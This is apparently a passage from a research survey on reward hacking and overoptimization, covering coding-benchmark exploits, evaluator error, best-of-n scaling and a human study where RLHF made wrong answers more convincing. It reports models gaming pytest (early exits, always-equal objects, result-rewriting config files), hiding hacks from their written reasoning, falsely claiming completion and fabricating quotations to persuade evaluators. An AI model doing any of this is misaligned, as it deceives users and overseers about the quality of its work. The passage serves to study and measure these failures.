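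No single candidate handles all three outputs well. Correctness is the clearest choice for tasks with a full specification, such as most programming and math problems. For other tasks, the better-informed verdict is more useful, provided someone specifies the extra resources before looking at the outputs. The causal test can then help explain how a bad output earned its score.

### How two coding studies count exploits

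Researchers who count exploits need a rule they can apply to thousands of outputs. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used a list of known mechanisms. They trained four language models to write Python programs, rewarding them for passing tests in pytest, a common testing tool. Because pytest runs the submitted code and loads the submitted files, a submission can interfere with its own test. It can end the test run early with a signal of success, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or include a configuration file that changes failed tests to passes in the results.

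Hu and colleagues counted a submission $s$ as a confirmed hack when it met three conditions:

$$D(s) \neq \varnothing, \qquad E_{\text{leaky}}(s) = 1, \qquad E_{\text{strict}}(s) = 0.$$

Here $D(s)$ is the set of listed mechanisms that a detector finds in the code. $E_{\text{leaky}}$ is the ordinary pytest check, and $E_{\text{strict}}$ is a separate check that calls the program directly and compares its answers with the expected ones. A value of 1 means a pass. The conditions make up for each other's weaknesses. Suspicious code might never run, or might sit in a program that is correct anyway, and the strict check might fail a program for an unrelated reason.

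The rule leaves out any exploit that isn't on the list. The strict check used the same test inputs as pytest, so a program that had stored the expected answers could pass both. Hu and colleagues found that such programs accounted for most of the strict passes by their two Qwen models. The rule didn't classify those programs as hacks, and they counted as successes in the strict pass rate.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a rule based on what the agent was trying to do. An exploit attempt is any trial in which the commands reveal an effort to raise the score by some means other than solving the engineering problem. The benchmark has 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Agents can test their work on some cases, but hidden cases determine the final score. AI reviewers read every trial, and people checked every attempt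 included in the count. They found attempts in 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3%.

This rule doesn't depend on a fixed list, and it includes attempts that fail. One model, GPT-6.1 Sol, tried to guess the random seeds behind the hidden cases and failed. Only eight of the 38 exploit attempts scored above zero. But the rule leaves out bad work that shows no sign of gaming. About one software attempt in seven passed every check on the cases the agent could see, then scored zero on the hidden ones. These failures were far more common than exploit attempts, and an evaluator with only the visible cases would have accepted them all.

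Gaming can be hard to distinguish from ordinary bad work. One task was to speed up MicroPython, a small version of the Python language. Cole and colleagues list Gemini 4 Argon's special shortcuts for the public test functions among the exploit attempts. Sol sped up the practice programs rather than MicroPython itself, which they discuss elsewhere as a failure to allow for unfamiliar cases. Both models fitted their work too closely to the visible cases, so a reviewer has to infer the purpose from the commands.

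The two rules can also give different results for a copied exploit. Hu and colleagues took models they had not trained to hack and gave them ten passing submissions from a hacking model as references. When the references came from a model that mainly used the configuration file, 84.9% of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions were confirmed hacks, compared with 18.6% when they came from a model that mainly ended the test run early. Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration files spread more easily because they look like reusable testing code. A model that copied one for that reason would meet the mechanism rule without showing any intent to cheat.

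Neither rule would count the leap-year program, which has no listed mechanism and no visible sign of gaming. Both rules count only recognized exploits, as do the red-team searches that include only outputs an evaluator rejects.

### Whether an undetectable exploit is an empty notion

One objection to this subject is that the idea of an exploit nobody can detect is empty. If no evaluator can distinguish an output from a good one, calling it bad seems to add nothing anyone could check or act on.

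This objection is persuasive mostly because it treats "undetected now" as "undetectable ever". The prime-number proof was already flawed when the reviewer stopped after five cases and missed the error, and anyone who factors 30,031 will find it.

An example from the Alignment Research Center illustrates the difference. A thief steals a diamond while raising a screen in front of the camera, and the screen shows a film of the diamond still in place. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, and so on. A person watching the video can notice the first nine attempts, but on the tenth the screen goes up entirely between two frames and the video looks normal.

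The ninth and tenth thefts differ only in the speed of the screen. If each attempt takes half as long as the one before, the tenth takes about two milliseconds, and a camera that recorded 1,000 frames a second would catch it. It would be odd to say that the tenth theft is real with the faster camera and meaningless with the slower one. The Alignment Research Center instead uses the sequence to motivate a training penalty on systems whose answers change sharply when the world has barely changed, and it gives counterexamples to that method, but these don't affect the point about cameras.

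To count an unrecognized exploit, a researcher needs an evaluator who accepts the output and a separate check that exposes it. Wen and colleagues used the full APPS tests as that check, and Cole and colleagues used the hidden cases. Such experiments therefore count only exploits that someone could detect.

The objection is stronger against flaws that no one could ever find. Some of these flaws are still well defined. For example, a program that would return a wrong answer for one pair of 64-bit numbers is wrong even if nobody ever tries that pair. But nobody could have evidence that a particular program had such a flaw, and a claim that such programs are common would be untestable. The hidden messages in the informed oversight problem are an intermediate case, since the evaluator can't find the message but the policy that hid it could reveal it.

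For some outputs, the objection is right. If the advice about the operation contains no false claims, and the patient would have approved of it without the praise, there may be nothing left to discover. Disagreement among informed people doesn't imply that one side has missed a flaw.

### Exploits, honest mistakes and deception

The definition of "exploit" used here doesn't require that the policy intended to fool anyone, though the word can suggest it. Whether the policy produced the output by mistake or through deception is a separate question.

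The same leap-year program could arise in three ways. In the first, a model writes the simple rule because many programs in its training data contain it, and nothing in the model represents the exception for 2100. The program is an honest mistake that happened to score well. In the second, the model at first writes the full rule about half the time, but the reward checks only two ordinary years and slightly favours shorter programs, so training makes the simple rule more common. The policy has learned to exploit the reward, but it need not represent anything about the evaluator. In the third, the only one that involves deliberate deception, the model represents the fact that 2100 is not a leap year, predicts that the evaluator won't test it, and leaves out the exception so that the evaluator will believe the program is complete.

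All three programs are identical and earn the same reward, so the reward alone can't steer training away from deception and toward honest error. A mistake or deception isn't an exploit if it earns a low reward, as when a wrong program fails the reward's tests or the reward model penalizes a lie.

Evidence about a policy's history is usually indirect. Cole and colleagues asked their fourteen models to forecast the hidden scores of their own runs, on a scale where 0 was the starting solution and 100 was an estimate of what is attainable. Every model overestimated, by 21 points on average, as one would expect if many of the failures were honest mistakes. This isn't conclusive, because a forecast is another output and may not match what the model represents internally.

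Hu and colleagues found behaviour that looks more like concealment, although the training gave no reward for hiding anything. They used an AI judge to label the reasoning that their models wrote alongside confirmed hacks. The two Qwen models omitted the hack from their reasoning or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B did so in nearly 100% of cases, mostly by omission.

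A model may act on something it never writes down, so leaving a step out of its written reasoning doesn't prove that it intended to mislead. In a related experiment, one Qwen model could still identify the three mechanisms as reward hacks when asked, but it described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking. Its ability to identify them makes a simple mistake an unlikely explanation. Hu and colleagues interpret the result as rationalization, which leaves open whether the model represented its explanation as false.

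Whether an error is deliberate affects which checks can find it. A reliable direct translator could expose the deliberate omission in the leap-year program but not the honest mistake, which someone would have to find by testing the year 2100.

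## The argument that stronger optimization produces more unrecognized exploits

A policy can write a faulty leap-year program by accident, and accidents give no reason to expect more unrecognized exploits as training continues. The argument that optimization makes them more common has five premises:

1. The training reward inherits the evaluator's errors.
2. Some bad outputs fool the evaluator.
3. Training removes failures that the evaluator notices and spares those that the evaluator misses.
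4. A more capable policy can produce more outputs that fool the evaluator.
5. Being right is not always cheaper than looking right.

A kind of output is "cheaper" if training has to change the policy less before the policy reliably produces it. If all five premises hold, a developer who trains harder against the same evaluator can expect fewer obvious failures and more hidden ones.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument, called the "Proxy Compression Hypothesis". A reward compresses many human goals into one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score. Optimization then pushes the policy toward these blind spots, because high reward is easier to get there. When developers update the policy and the evaluator in turn, the two can also end up with the same blind spots instead of removing them. The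 claim that high reward is easier to get in blind spots most needs evidence, because the rest of the hypothesis leads to hidden errors only if that claim is true.

### Objections to the premises

Evaluators make many of their mistakes at random, and a reward model need not reproduce those. If evaluators randomly pick the worse of two answers 30% of the time, the better answer still wins most comparisons, and a reward model with enough data will learn to score it higher. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a similar result for a method that chooses one response from a set. The method compares every pair of responses once, with noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and chooses the response that wins the largest share of its comparisons. As the set grows, the expected gap between the chosen response and the best one shrinks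 to zero.

That proof assumes the better response is always more likely to win. Random errors mostly average out, but the reward inherits systematic ones. If evaluators consistently favour confident wrong answers, extra comparisons only reinforce the wrong ranking. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball, and they list errors of this sort as the main thing their own experiment couldn't capture.

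Developers can also replace the evaluator with an automatic check, as they do for math problems. This removes human error, but exploits are still possible in whatever the check doesn't cover, such as the reasoning behind a correct final answer.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of people grading language-model answers, found that evaluators had trouble noticing logical contradictions and subtle biases. Evaluators tended to trust fluent, well-organized answers, and then filled in gaps or treated speculation as reasonable elaboration. They often skimmed or looked for keywords.

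A better objection, that convincing errors may be too rare to matter, holds for weak selection but not for strong selection. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is wrong in a way that the evaluator would score above every correct answer. If we sample ten answers and keep the highest-scoring one, the chance of drawing such an error is 0.1%. With 10,000 samples, it is 63%. Reward models may also be least reliable on rare errors, since *Rewarding Curse* (2025) found that they struggled to identify wrong answers that appeared infrequently among a model's samples.

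Training may not spare hidden failures, because corrections to visible ones might generalize. A policy that loses reward for obvious arithmetic slips might learn to check its arithmetic, which would remove subtle slips as well. This could well happen where visible and hidden errors have a common cause. However, the reward does not separately encourage fixing hidden errors, since a correct answer earns no more than a wrong one the evaluator already approves of.

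The evidence is weakest for the premise about capability. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between training reward and gold score, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarizes mixed results from the literature. More capable agents often reached a higher training reward and a lower true reward than weaker agents, but in one comparison of methods that train directly on preferences, a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than a 1-billion-parameter model.

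Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, which is too few to establish a trend. They had no human judgments, so they couldn't tell whether the larger policy was better at fooling people. They considered their models too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately and warned against extrapolating to stronger ones. Even so, their result is a good reason not to assume that capability makes exploitation worse, since a more capable policy can solve more of the problems as well as write more convincing errors.

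The last premise says that being right is "not always" easier than only looking right, and which is easier also depends on the task. If someone asks for two factors of 30,031 and multiplies the numbers they receive, they will catch any wrong answer, so the easiest way to look right is to be right. On an impossible task, no correct output exists, so only a false one can earn approval. The premise is easy to accept, but it matters more how often being right is easier, and by how much.

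### What happens to 100 outputs

Suppose a policy produces 100 outputs, of which 50 are correct, 40 are visibly wrong and 10 are convincingly wrong. The evaluator approves the correct and the convincingly wrong ones. The policy is then trained to win approval until it makes no visible errors. The table shows three possible results.

| | Correct | Visibly wrong | Convincingly wrong | Wrong share of approved outputs |
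|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17% |
| Correct and convincing outputs keep their proportions | 83 | 0 | 17 | 17% |
| All visible errors become correct | 90 | 0 | 10 | 10% |
| All visible errors become convincing | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% |

When the proportions stay the same, correct outputs still outnumber convincing errors by five to one. Total error falls from 50 to 17, while unnoticed error rises from 10 to 17. For many uses, the fall in total error makes this a large improvement.

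In this case, a person who uses only approved outputs is no worse off per output, since one in six is wrong both before and after training. The number of unnoticed errors rises because the evaluator now approves all 100 outputs instead of 60. Whether that matters depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a visible error does 1 unit of harm in wasted time and an unnoticed one does $k$ units, the total harm is $40 + 10k$ before training and about $16.7k$ afterward. Training therefore increases the total harm when $k$ exceeds 6. These totals leave out the benefit of 33 more correct outputs.

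If a fraction $s$ of the visible errors become correct and the rest become convincing, the policy ends with $50 + 40s$ correct outputs and $10 + 40(1-s)$ unnoticed errors. Training then reduces total error if $s$ is above zero, but it also increases unnoticed error unless $s$ is one. To reduce unnoticed error, training would also have to correct some of the ten errors the evaluator already approves.

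The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows what determines $s$. If approved outputs get a reward of 1 and rejected ones get 0, the formula multiplies the probability of every approved output, right or wrong, by $e^{1/\beta}$ before normalizing. With $\beta = 0.5$, about 76 out of 100 outputs are correct, 8 are visible errors and 15 are convincing errors. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the mix approaches 83 correct outputs and 17 convincing errors.

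This calculation assumes that the policy has the same chance of producing each kind of output on every prompt. Suppose instead that the 100 outputs answer 50 easy prompts, which the policy always gets right, and 50 hard ones, which it always gets wrong. On the hard prompts, 80% of its answers are visibly wrong and 20% are convincingly wrong. The totals before training are still 50 correct outputs, 40 visible errors and 10 convincing errors. But the formula applies to each prompt separately, so training can only replace the visible errors on hard prompts with convincing ones. The policy ends with 50 correct outputs and 50 convincing errors.

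If the policy has a 0.1% chance of answering a hard prompt correctly, moving all its probability to correct answers would take a KL divergence of $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give). Moving it all to convincing errors, which start at 20%, would take only $\log 5$, or 1.6 nats. Both earn the same reward, so the KL penalty favours the errors. In this model, the divergence needed to reach either kind of answer depends only on how likely that kind was at the start. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, a theoretical study of choosing among sampled answers, also emphasizes coverage, which is roughly how much probability the original policy gives to good responses.

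Real training doesn't have to follow the formula. A policy may learn something that helps on many prompts at once, either a general skill that makes correct answers easier to produce or a persuasive style. Developers who want to predict the outcome need to know which of the two is easier to learn from their tasks.

In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) report measurements that resemble the 100-output example. They used GSM8K, a collection of school-level math problems, and counted a response as successful only if it followed the required format, with the final answer in a box, and met the rest of the task's requirements. They then trained the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without fitting a separate reward model.

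Success rose from 30.2% to 64.7%, and the share of responses with the right format rose from 42% to 98%. The difference, which is the share of responses that had the right format but still failed, rose from about 12% to 33%, even though total failure fell from 70% to 35%. A reviewer who checked only the format would have seen the failure rate fall from 58% to 2% while missing nearly three times as many failures as before.

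The share of correctly formatted responses that were wrong rose from 28% to 34%, which is somewhat worse than if the proportions had stayed constant. In another domain, which Cieślak and Łubiński call "engine", the component check tested feasibility. About 90% of the outputs that passed this check failed overall, both before and after training, so the proportions were nearly constant. These figures are totals, so they don't show what happened to particular outputs. A format check is also far weaker than a person reading the answer. The figures show that selection can have this effect on a weak check, but not how often training fools a careful evaluator.

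Training of this kind also makes the evaluator look worse even if the evaluator hasn't changed. In the 100-output example, the evaluator rejects 40 of the 50 wrong outputs before training and none of the 17 afterward. Cieślak and Łubiński express the effect through AUC, the chance that a checker scores a random success above a random failure, with ties counting as half. If $q$ is the share of failures that have the right format, a perfect format checker has

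$$\mathrm{AUC} = (1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot\tfrac12 = 1 - \frac{q}{2}.$$

On GSM8K, $q$ rose from 0.16 to 0.96. The perfect checker's AUC therefore fell from 0.92 to 0.52, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The learned format checker's AUC fell by almost the same amount, although it still recognized format failures with 99.5% accuracy.

Developers who see such a fall may retrain the checker on the new policy's outputs, which contain hardly any format failures. In an experiment with ECG data, Cieślak and Łubiński found that this kind of retraining made a checker worse at its original task and led to more violations of the constraint it was supposed to enforce. Keeping old failures in the training data prevented the damage. Without those failures, the visible errors that training removed can come back.

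### Selecting on value plus error

The 100-output example treats approval as yes or no. Reward models give graded scores, and for these the argument has a statistical form. Write the score of an output as

$$S = V + X,$$

where $V$ is its true quality and $X$ is the error in its score. Someone who selects outputs with a high $S$ gets outputs that are better than average and also outputs whose errors happen to be large and positive. If $V$ and $X$ are independent, follow normal distributions and average zero, then

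$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

With a quality variance of 1 and an error variance of 4, outputs that score 5 have an average quality of 1 and an average error of 4. On average, they are much worse than their scores suggest but still better than the average output. Gao and colleagues point out that in this model a higher score always means higher expected quality, so the model can't explain why their gold score eventually fell.

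Splitting the error in two shows what happens when developers improve the reward model but keep the same evaluator. Let $X = E + M$, where $E$ is evaluator error and $M$ is reward-model error, and give $V$, $E$ and $M$ variances of 1, 1 and 2. Outputs that score two standard deviations above average have a mean quality of 1, a mean evaluator error of 1 and a mean reward-model error of 2. If retraining removes $M$ completely, outputs that score two standard deviations above average have a mean quality of 1.41 and a mean evaluator error of 1.41. The selected outputs are better, but the evaluator also unknowingly overrates them by more, as in the 100-output example with constant proportions.

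Selection does more damage when errors vary more for some outputs than for others. Suppose the standard deviation of the error is 0.5 for the 99% of outputs that are easy to judge and 2 for the 1% that are hard to judge. True quality has the same distribution in both groups, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The hard-to-judge group then makes up about 20% of the outputs that score above 3 and 97% of those that score above 5.

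Average quality falls from 2.3 to 1.2 when the cutoff rises from 3 to 5. Without the hard-to-judge outputs, it would rise from 2.7 to 4.2. The stricter cutoff lowers quality because a very high score is more often a sign of a large error than of exceptional quality. In this example, once nearly every selected output comes from the hard-to-judge group, raising the cutoff further slowly improves quality again.

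The example also assumes the two groups are equally good on average. If the hard-to-judge outputs were mostly ambitious, high-quality work, selecting more of them could help.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out when the statistical argument succeeds and when it fails. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their results depend on how quickly large errors become rare. An error $X$ is heavy-tailed if

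$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\Pr(X>x)=\infty \quad\text{for every } t>0,$$

which means that very large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Otherwise it is light-tailed, as a normal distribution is.

If the error is independent of quality and has a light enough tail, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of selected outputs grows without limit as the cutoff rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, average quality falls back to its level before selection, because an extreme score nearly always results from one huge error. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because a policy can raise its average reward by any amount by giving a tiny extra probability to outputs with huge errors.

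Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that stronger selection keeps improving quality unless the errors are also independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues consider a quality with a standard normal distribution and a score that is exact except when quality lies between −1 and 1, where it has a normally distributed error with variance 4. The score is right on average at every level of quality. But a score of 10 almost certainly belongs to a mediocre output with a large error, because an output whose true quality is 10 is far rarer. Kwa and colleagues state that the average quality of selected outputs tends to 0 as the cutoff rises. The limit should be 1, because the mediocre outputs most likely to reach a high score are those with quality near 1, but their conclusion that further selection stops helping still holds.

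They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of a chat model's 16,000 responses looked approximately normal, as did the smaller reward model's scores for random text. The larger model's scores for random text were harder to interpret. A search for unusually high-scoring text found one sequence that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Using that sequence in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats, because the chat model was so unlikely to write it, and would raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

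These measurements suggest that errors are light-tailed, at least in these two small models, which counts against the most extreme version of the argument. Kwa and colleagues think that Gao and colleagues' gold score fell because error and quality depended on each other. That dependence is also what matters for evaluator error, since people misjudge some kinds of work much more than others. An evaluator who only approves or rejects can't make a heavy-tailed error, because the reward has just two values. Even so, the 100-output example ends with 50 convincing errors in the worst case.

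### Reward overoptimization and best-of-*n* sampling

Experiments on reward overoptimization have tested the general pattern, in which more optimization first raises and then lowers true quality. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to this in 2022. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under best-of-$n$ sampling was approximately

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

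where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ here are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. They chose this form from data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt and then tested it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they lost less quality at a given distance. Gao and colleagues attribute the $\beta$ term mostly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout that data but stop being better beyond a certain length.

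More comparisons can delay the fall. Aouad and colleagues studied how much quality a policy can gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $p$ is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The average gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

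Once the budget $K$ exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further can't raise this limit and may lead to overoptimization. When data limits the gain, adding more data helps slowly, because doubling the gain requires making the logarithm about four times as large. In experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. If a person supplied the comparisons instead, the same law would describe gains in that person's approval. More data would then let developers optimize harder for approval, including approval that the person gives by mistake.

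Math problems offer a better standard because researchers can check final answers against a key. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested two models with 7 billion parameters each, small for the time. A learned verifier scored the models' reasoning and directed the search toward the paths it rated highly. With few samples, guided search did better than repeated sampling without guidance. As the number of samples grew, the advantage shrank, and eventually guided search did worse. The pattern appeared with both models, two problem sets and two kinds of verifier.

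Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured how accuracy rose and then fell in ordinary best-of-$n$ sampling, with up to 512 answers per problem from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, a harder set of math problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BBH-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

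They then tried to correct this by training a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and treating high prediction error as a sign that an answer was unusual. Subtracting a penalty for unusual answers raised peak accuracy on GSM8K to 82.6%, and accuracy with 512 samples was 81.1%. On BBH-Hard, accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0% when they combined the penalty with the reward, but stayed near 22% when they selected answers by the penalty alone. They had trained the second network only on GSM8K, so the method worked to some extent on unfamiliar tasks.

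Accuracy fell against an answer key in these results, so overoptimization is hard to dismiss as a product of the gold-model experiments. The fall isn't inevitable, since a better selection rule removed most of it on GSM8K. But the results don't show that the selected answers would fool anyone. In an example from Yu, Wu and Block, a student asks how many pages someone writes in a year. The response the reward model scores highest begins with a polite phrase and then gives 100, which a person who did the multiplication would reject because the answer is 624.

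Like the KL penalty, this one might help least against errors that fool people, because a convincing wrong answer may look typical. An evaluator's approval also might not fall when accuracy does. If a right answer scores 0.89 and a wrong one 0.90, a selector that always picks the wrong one slightly raises the average score while accuracy drops to zero. Wen and colleagues' human study can test whether this happens with people, although critics argue that its evaluators lacked information they needed.

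### The argument applied to automated alignment research

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute apply the argument to a task with no answer key. They consider a plan to have AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The agents' work would support an estimate of how likely the next AI system is to pursue hidden goals. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

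They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people judge with systematic errors. One example is deciding how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a more powerful one. Human researchers make mistakes on such tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons to expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to find.

One of the four arguments concerns optimization pressure. Training on human feedback makes an agent's research look correct to human judges, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones they miss. This is the argument from the five premises, and it has the most empirical support of the four. The GSM8K figures show the effect with a very weak check, and Wen and colleagues tested for it with human evaluators. Neither study involved alignment research, where evaluators have much less to check an answer against.

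Agents may also make alien mistakes, which are unlike those people make and so may escape reviewers who look for familiar ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests another model for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. The example illustrates the idea but is not evidence that reviewers miss alien mistakes more often than familiar ones, and some may be easier to notice because they are strange.

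Another reason is that future solutions may depend on arguments that people can't follow, perhaps because they use unfamiliar concepts. Evaluators then couldn't reliably tell a good argument from a bad one, and their approval would depend on how the argument looked. This is a prediction about systems more capable than today's, so current data can't settle it.

Finally, agents that share weights, training data and training methods may make the same mistakes. If ten papers each have a 20% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten instead rely on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and are wrong exactly when it is false, the chance is 20%. The paper does not measure how strongly errors in agents' research correlate, or whether they correlate more than errors in human research. Human researchers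 also share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues mention the luminiferous ether, a substance that many nineteenth-century physicists wrongly believed carried light.

The figures the paper cites measure how often models misbehave on hard tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues also cite compelling but false mathematical proofs, and they acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The figures therefore don't show that agents' errors are harder to find than human ones. They are more relevant to the relative difficulty of being right and looking right, since a model can't earn approval by succeeding at an impossible task.

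Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that could provide better evidence. Researchers could train agents for a novice's approval on tasks that an expert can judge reliably but the novice can't. Treating the expert's verdict as the truth, they could then count how many of the visible errors the training corrects and how many it only makes convincing.

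## A human study in which RLHF made wrong answers more convincing

In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, Wen and colleagues ran an experiment much like the one Bowkis and colleagues suggest. They trained policies to win approval, asked people to judge the outputs under a time limit, and compared the verdicts with answer keys and full test suites. Evaluators approved more outputs from the trained policies, although the share of correct outputs hardly changed, and they accepted many more of the wrong ones. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026) that flaws in the training setup may explain much of the effect.

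### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about long passages. For each question, a policy chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. One policy trained against a reward model built for this task from 8,525 scored examples. Another trained against a general reward model fitted to 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from different chatbots. In the programming task, a third policy wrote solutions to APPS problems and was rewarded for passing each problem's two simplest tests.

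All three policies had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on example answers, 531 for reading and 2,148 for programming. This produced the initial policy, which was the baseline. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 8,525 reading questions or 2,165 programming problems.

Evaluators of the reading task saw the question, the passage, both options, and the policy's answer and argument. They had three minutes to decide which option was correct. Evaluators of programs had ten minutes and could run the code on tests they wrote. No evaluator knew which policy had produced an output or judged the same question twice. The programming interface blocked copying to prevent evaluators from pasting the code into ChatGPT.

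The researchers hired 45 native English speakers for the reading task, including teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each judged ten practice arguments, and the 35 who did well enough went on to the main experiment. For programming, they hired 20 people, mostly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept ten. They dropped people who were very inaccurate, agreed blindly with the policy, cheated or wrote careless tests. The remaining evaluators should therefore have been harder to fool than the original group.

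Evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The study counted only ratings above 50% as approval, so evaluators who were unsure and chose 50% counted as disapproving.

Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts: \$3 rather than \$1.50 on the reading task. For programs, a verdict given with full confidence earned \$9 if correct and \$1 if wrong, one given with 75% confidence earned \$4 or \$2, and "unsure" always earned \$2. If a verdict has probability $p$ of being correct, full confidence earns $1 + 8p$ dollars on average and 75% confidence earns $2 + 2p$. Full confidence therefore pays more on average whenever $p$ exceeds one in six, so an evaluator who thought a verdict more likely right than wrong would maximize their expected pay by claiming to be certain. Wen and colleagues designed the scheme to discourage "unsure" and warn against treating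 the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

### What changed after training

The table compares each trained policy with its initial policy. The evaluation error rate is the share of all outputs, right or wrong, that evaluators misjudged.

| Setup | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluation error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
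| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. With the general reward model, Chandna and colleagues put the original policy's accuracy at about 52% before training and 50% after, the same as guessing between two options. In the task-specific setup, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained policy's answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

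One can work out from these figures where the extra approval came from. Let $a$ be the share of outputs that evaluators approved, $e$ the share they misjudged, and $c$ the share that were correct. Let $r$ be the share that were both right and approved, and $w$ the share that were wrong and approved. Then

$$a = r + w, \qquad e = w + (c - r).$$

The second equation holds because evaluators make two kinds of mistake, approving a wrong output and rejecting a right one. If correctness doesn't change, the changes in the other quantities satisfy

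$$\Delta w = \frac{\Delta a + \Delta e}{2}, \qquad \Delta r = \frac{\Delta a - \Delta e}{2}.$$

In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and error by 14.4, so evaluators approved about 14 more wrong programs per 100 and no more right ones. With the general reward model, they approved about eight more wrong answers per 100 and one more right answer. In the task-specific setup, they approved about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and five fewer right ones. Each point of improvement in correctness would lower the change in wrong approvals by half a point and raise the change in right approvals by the same amount, so a small improvement wouldn't change these figures much.

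This is close to the worst case in the earlier example of 100 outputs, where training makes visible errors convincing without correcting any of them. All three training runs would have looked successful to a developer who tracked only approval.

The false positive rates come only from questions that both policies got wrong. For each task, the researchers sampled 200 questions, half that both policies got right and half that both got wrong. They added 50 that only one policy got right, then reweighted the verdicts so that approval, correctness and overall error would reflect performance on the average question.

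The comparison leaves out every question whose answer training corrected, so the rise can't come merely from the removal of easily caught errors, as the fall in the GSM8K format checker's AUC did. The comparison is especially close on the reading task because each question had only two options. If both policies were wrong, they had chosen the same option, and only their arguments could differ. For the policy trained with the general reward model, evaluators caught 53.3% of the wrong answers before training and 29.8% after it.

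Wrong programs are harder to compare, because one can be much closer to correct than another. A program that fails on a single rare input deserves more credit than one that fails on everything, and is also harder to catch. Wen and colleagues give APPS test results for four pairs of wrong programs. The trained policy's program passed a larger share of the tests than the initial policy's in two pairs and a smaller share in the other two, so greater correctness doesn't explain all of the misses. The four pairs were hand-picked, so they can't show how often greater correctness does explain a miss.

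### How wrong answers persuaded readers

The initial policy also invented evidence, but often badly. One question asked why a doctor could examine Parks, an alien living on Earth, without becoming suspicious. The correct answer was that his species had almost the same anatomy as humans. Both policies answered that his disguise was too good, and both supplied what Wen and colleagues describe as a fabricated quotation in which the doctor calls him a fine specimen of a human being. The initial policy's version ended with a garbled sentence, and the evaluator decided that the quotation didn't support the answer. The trained policy's version was cleaner and more detailed, and the evaluator accepted it as direct evidence.

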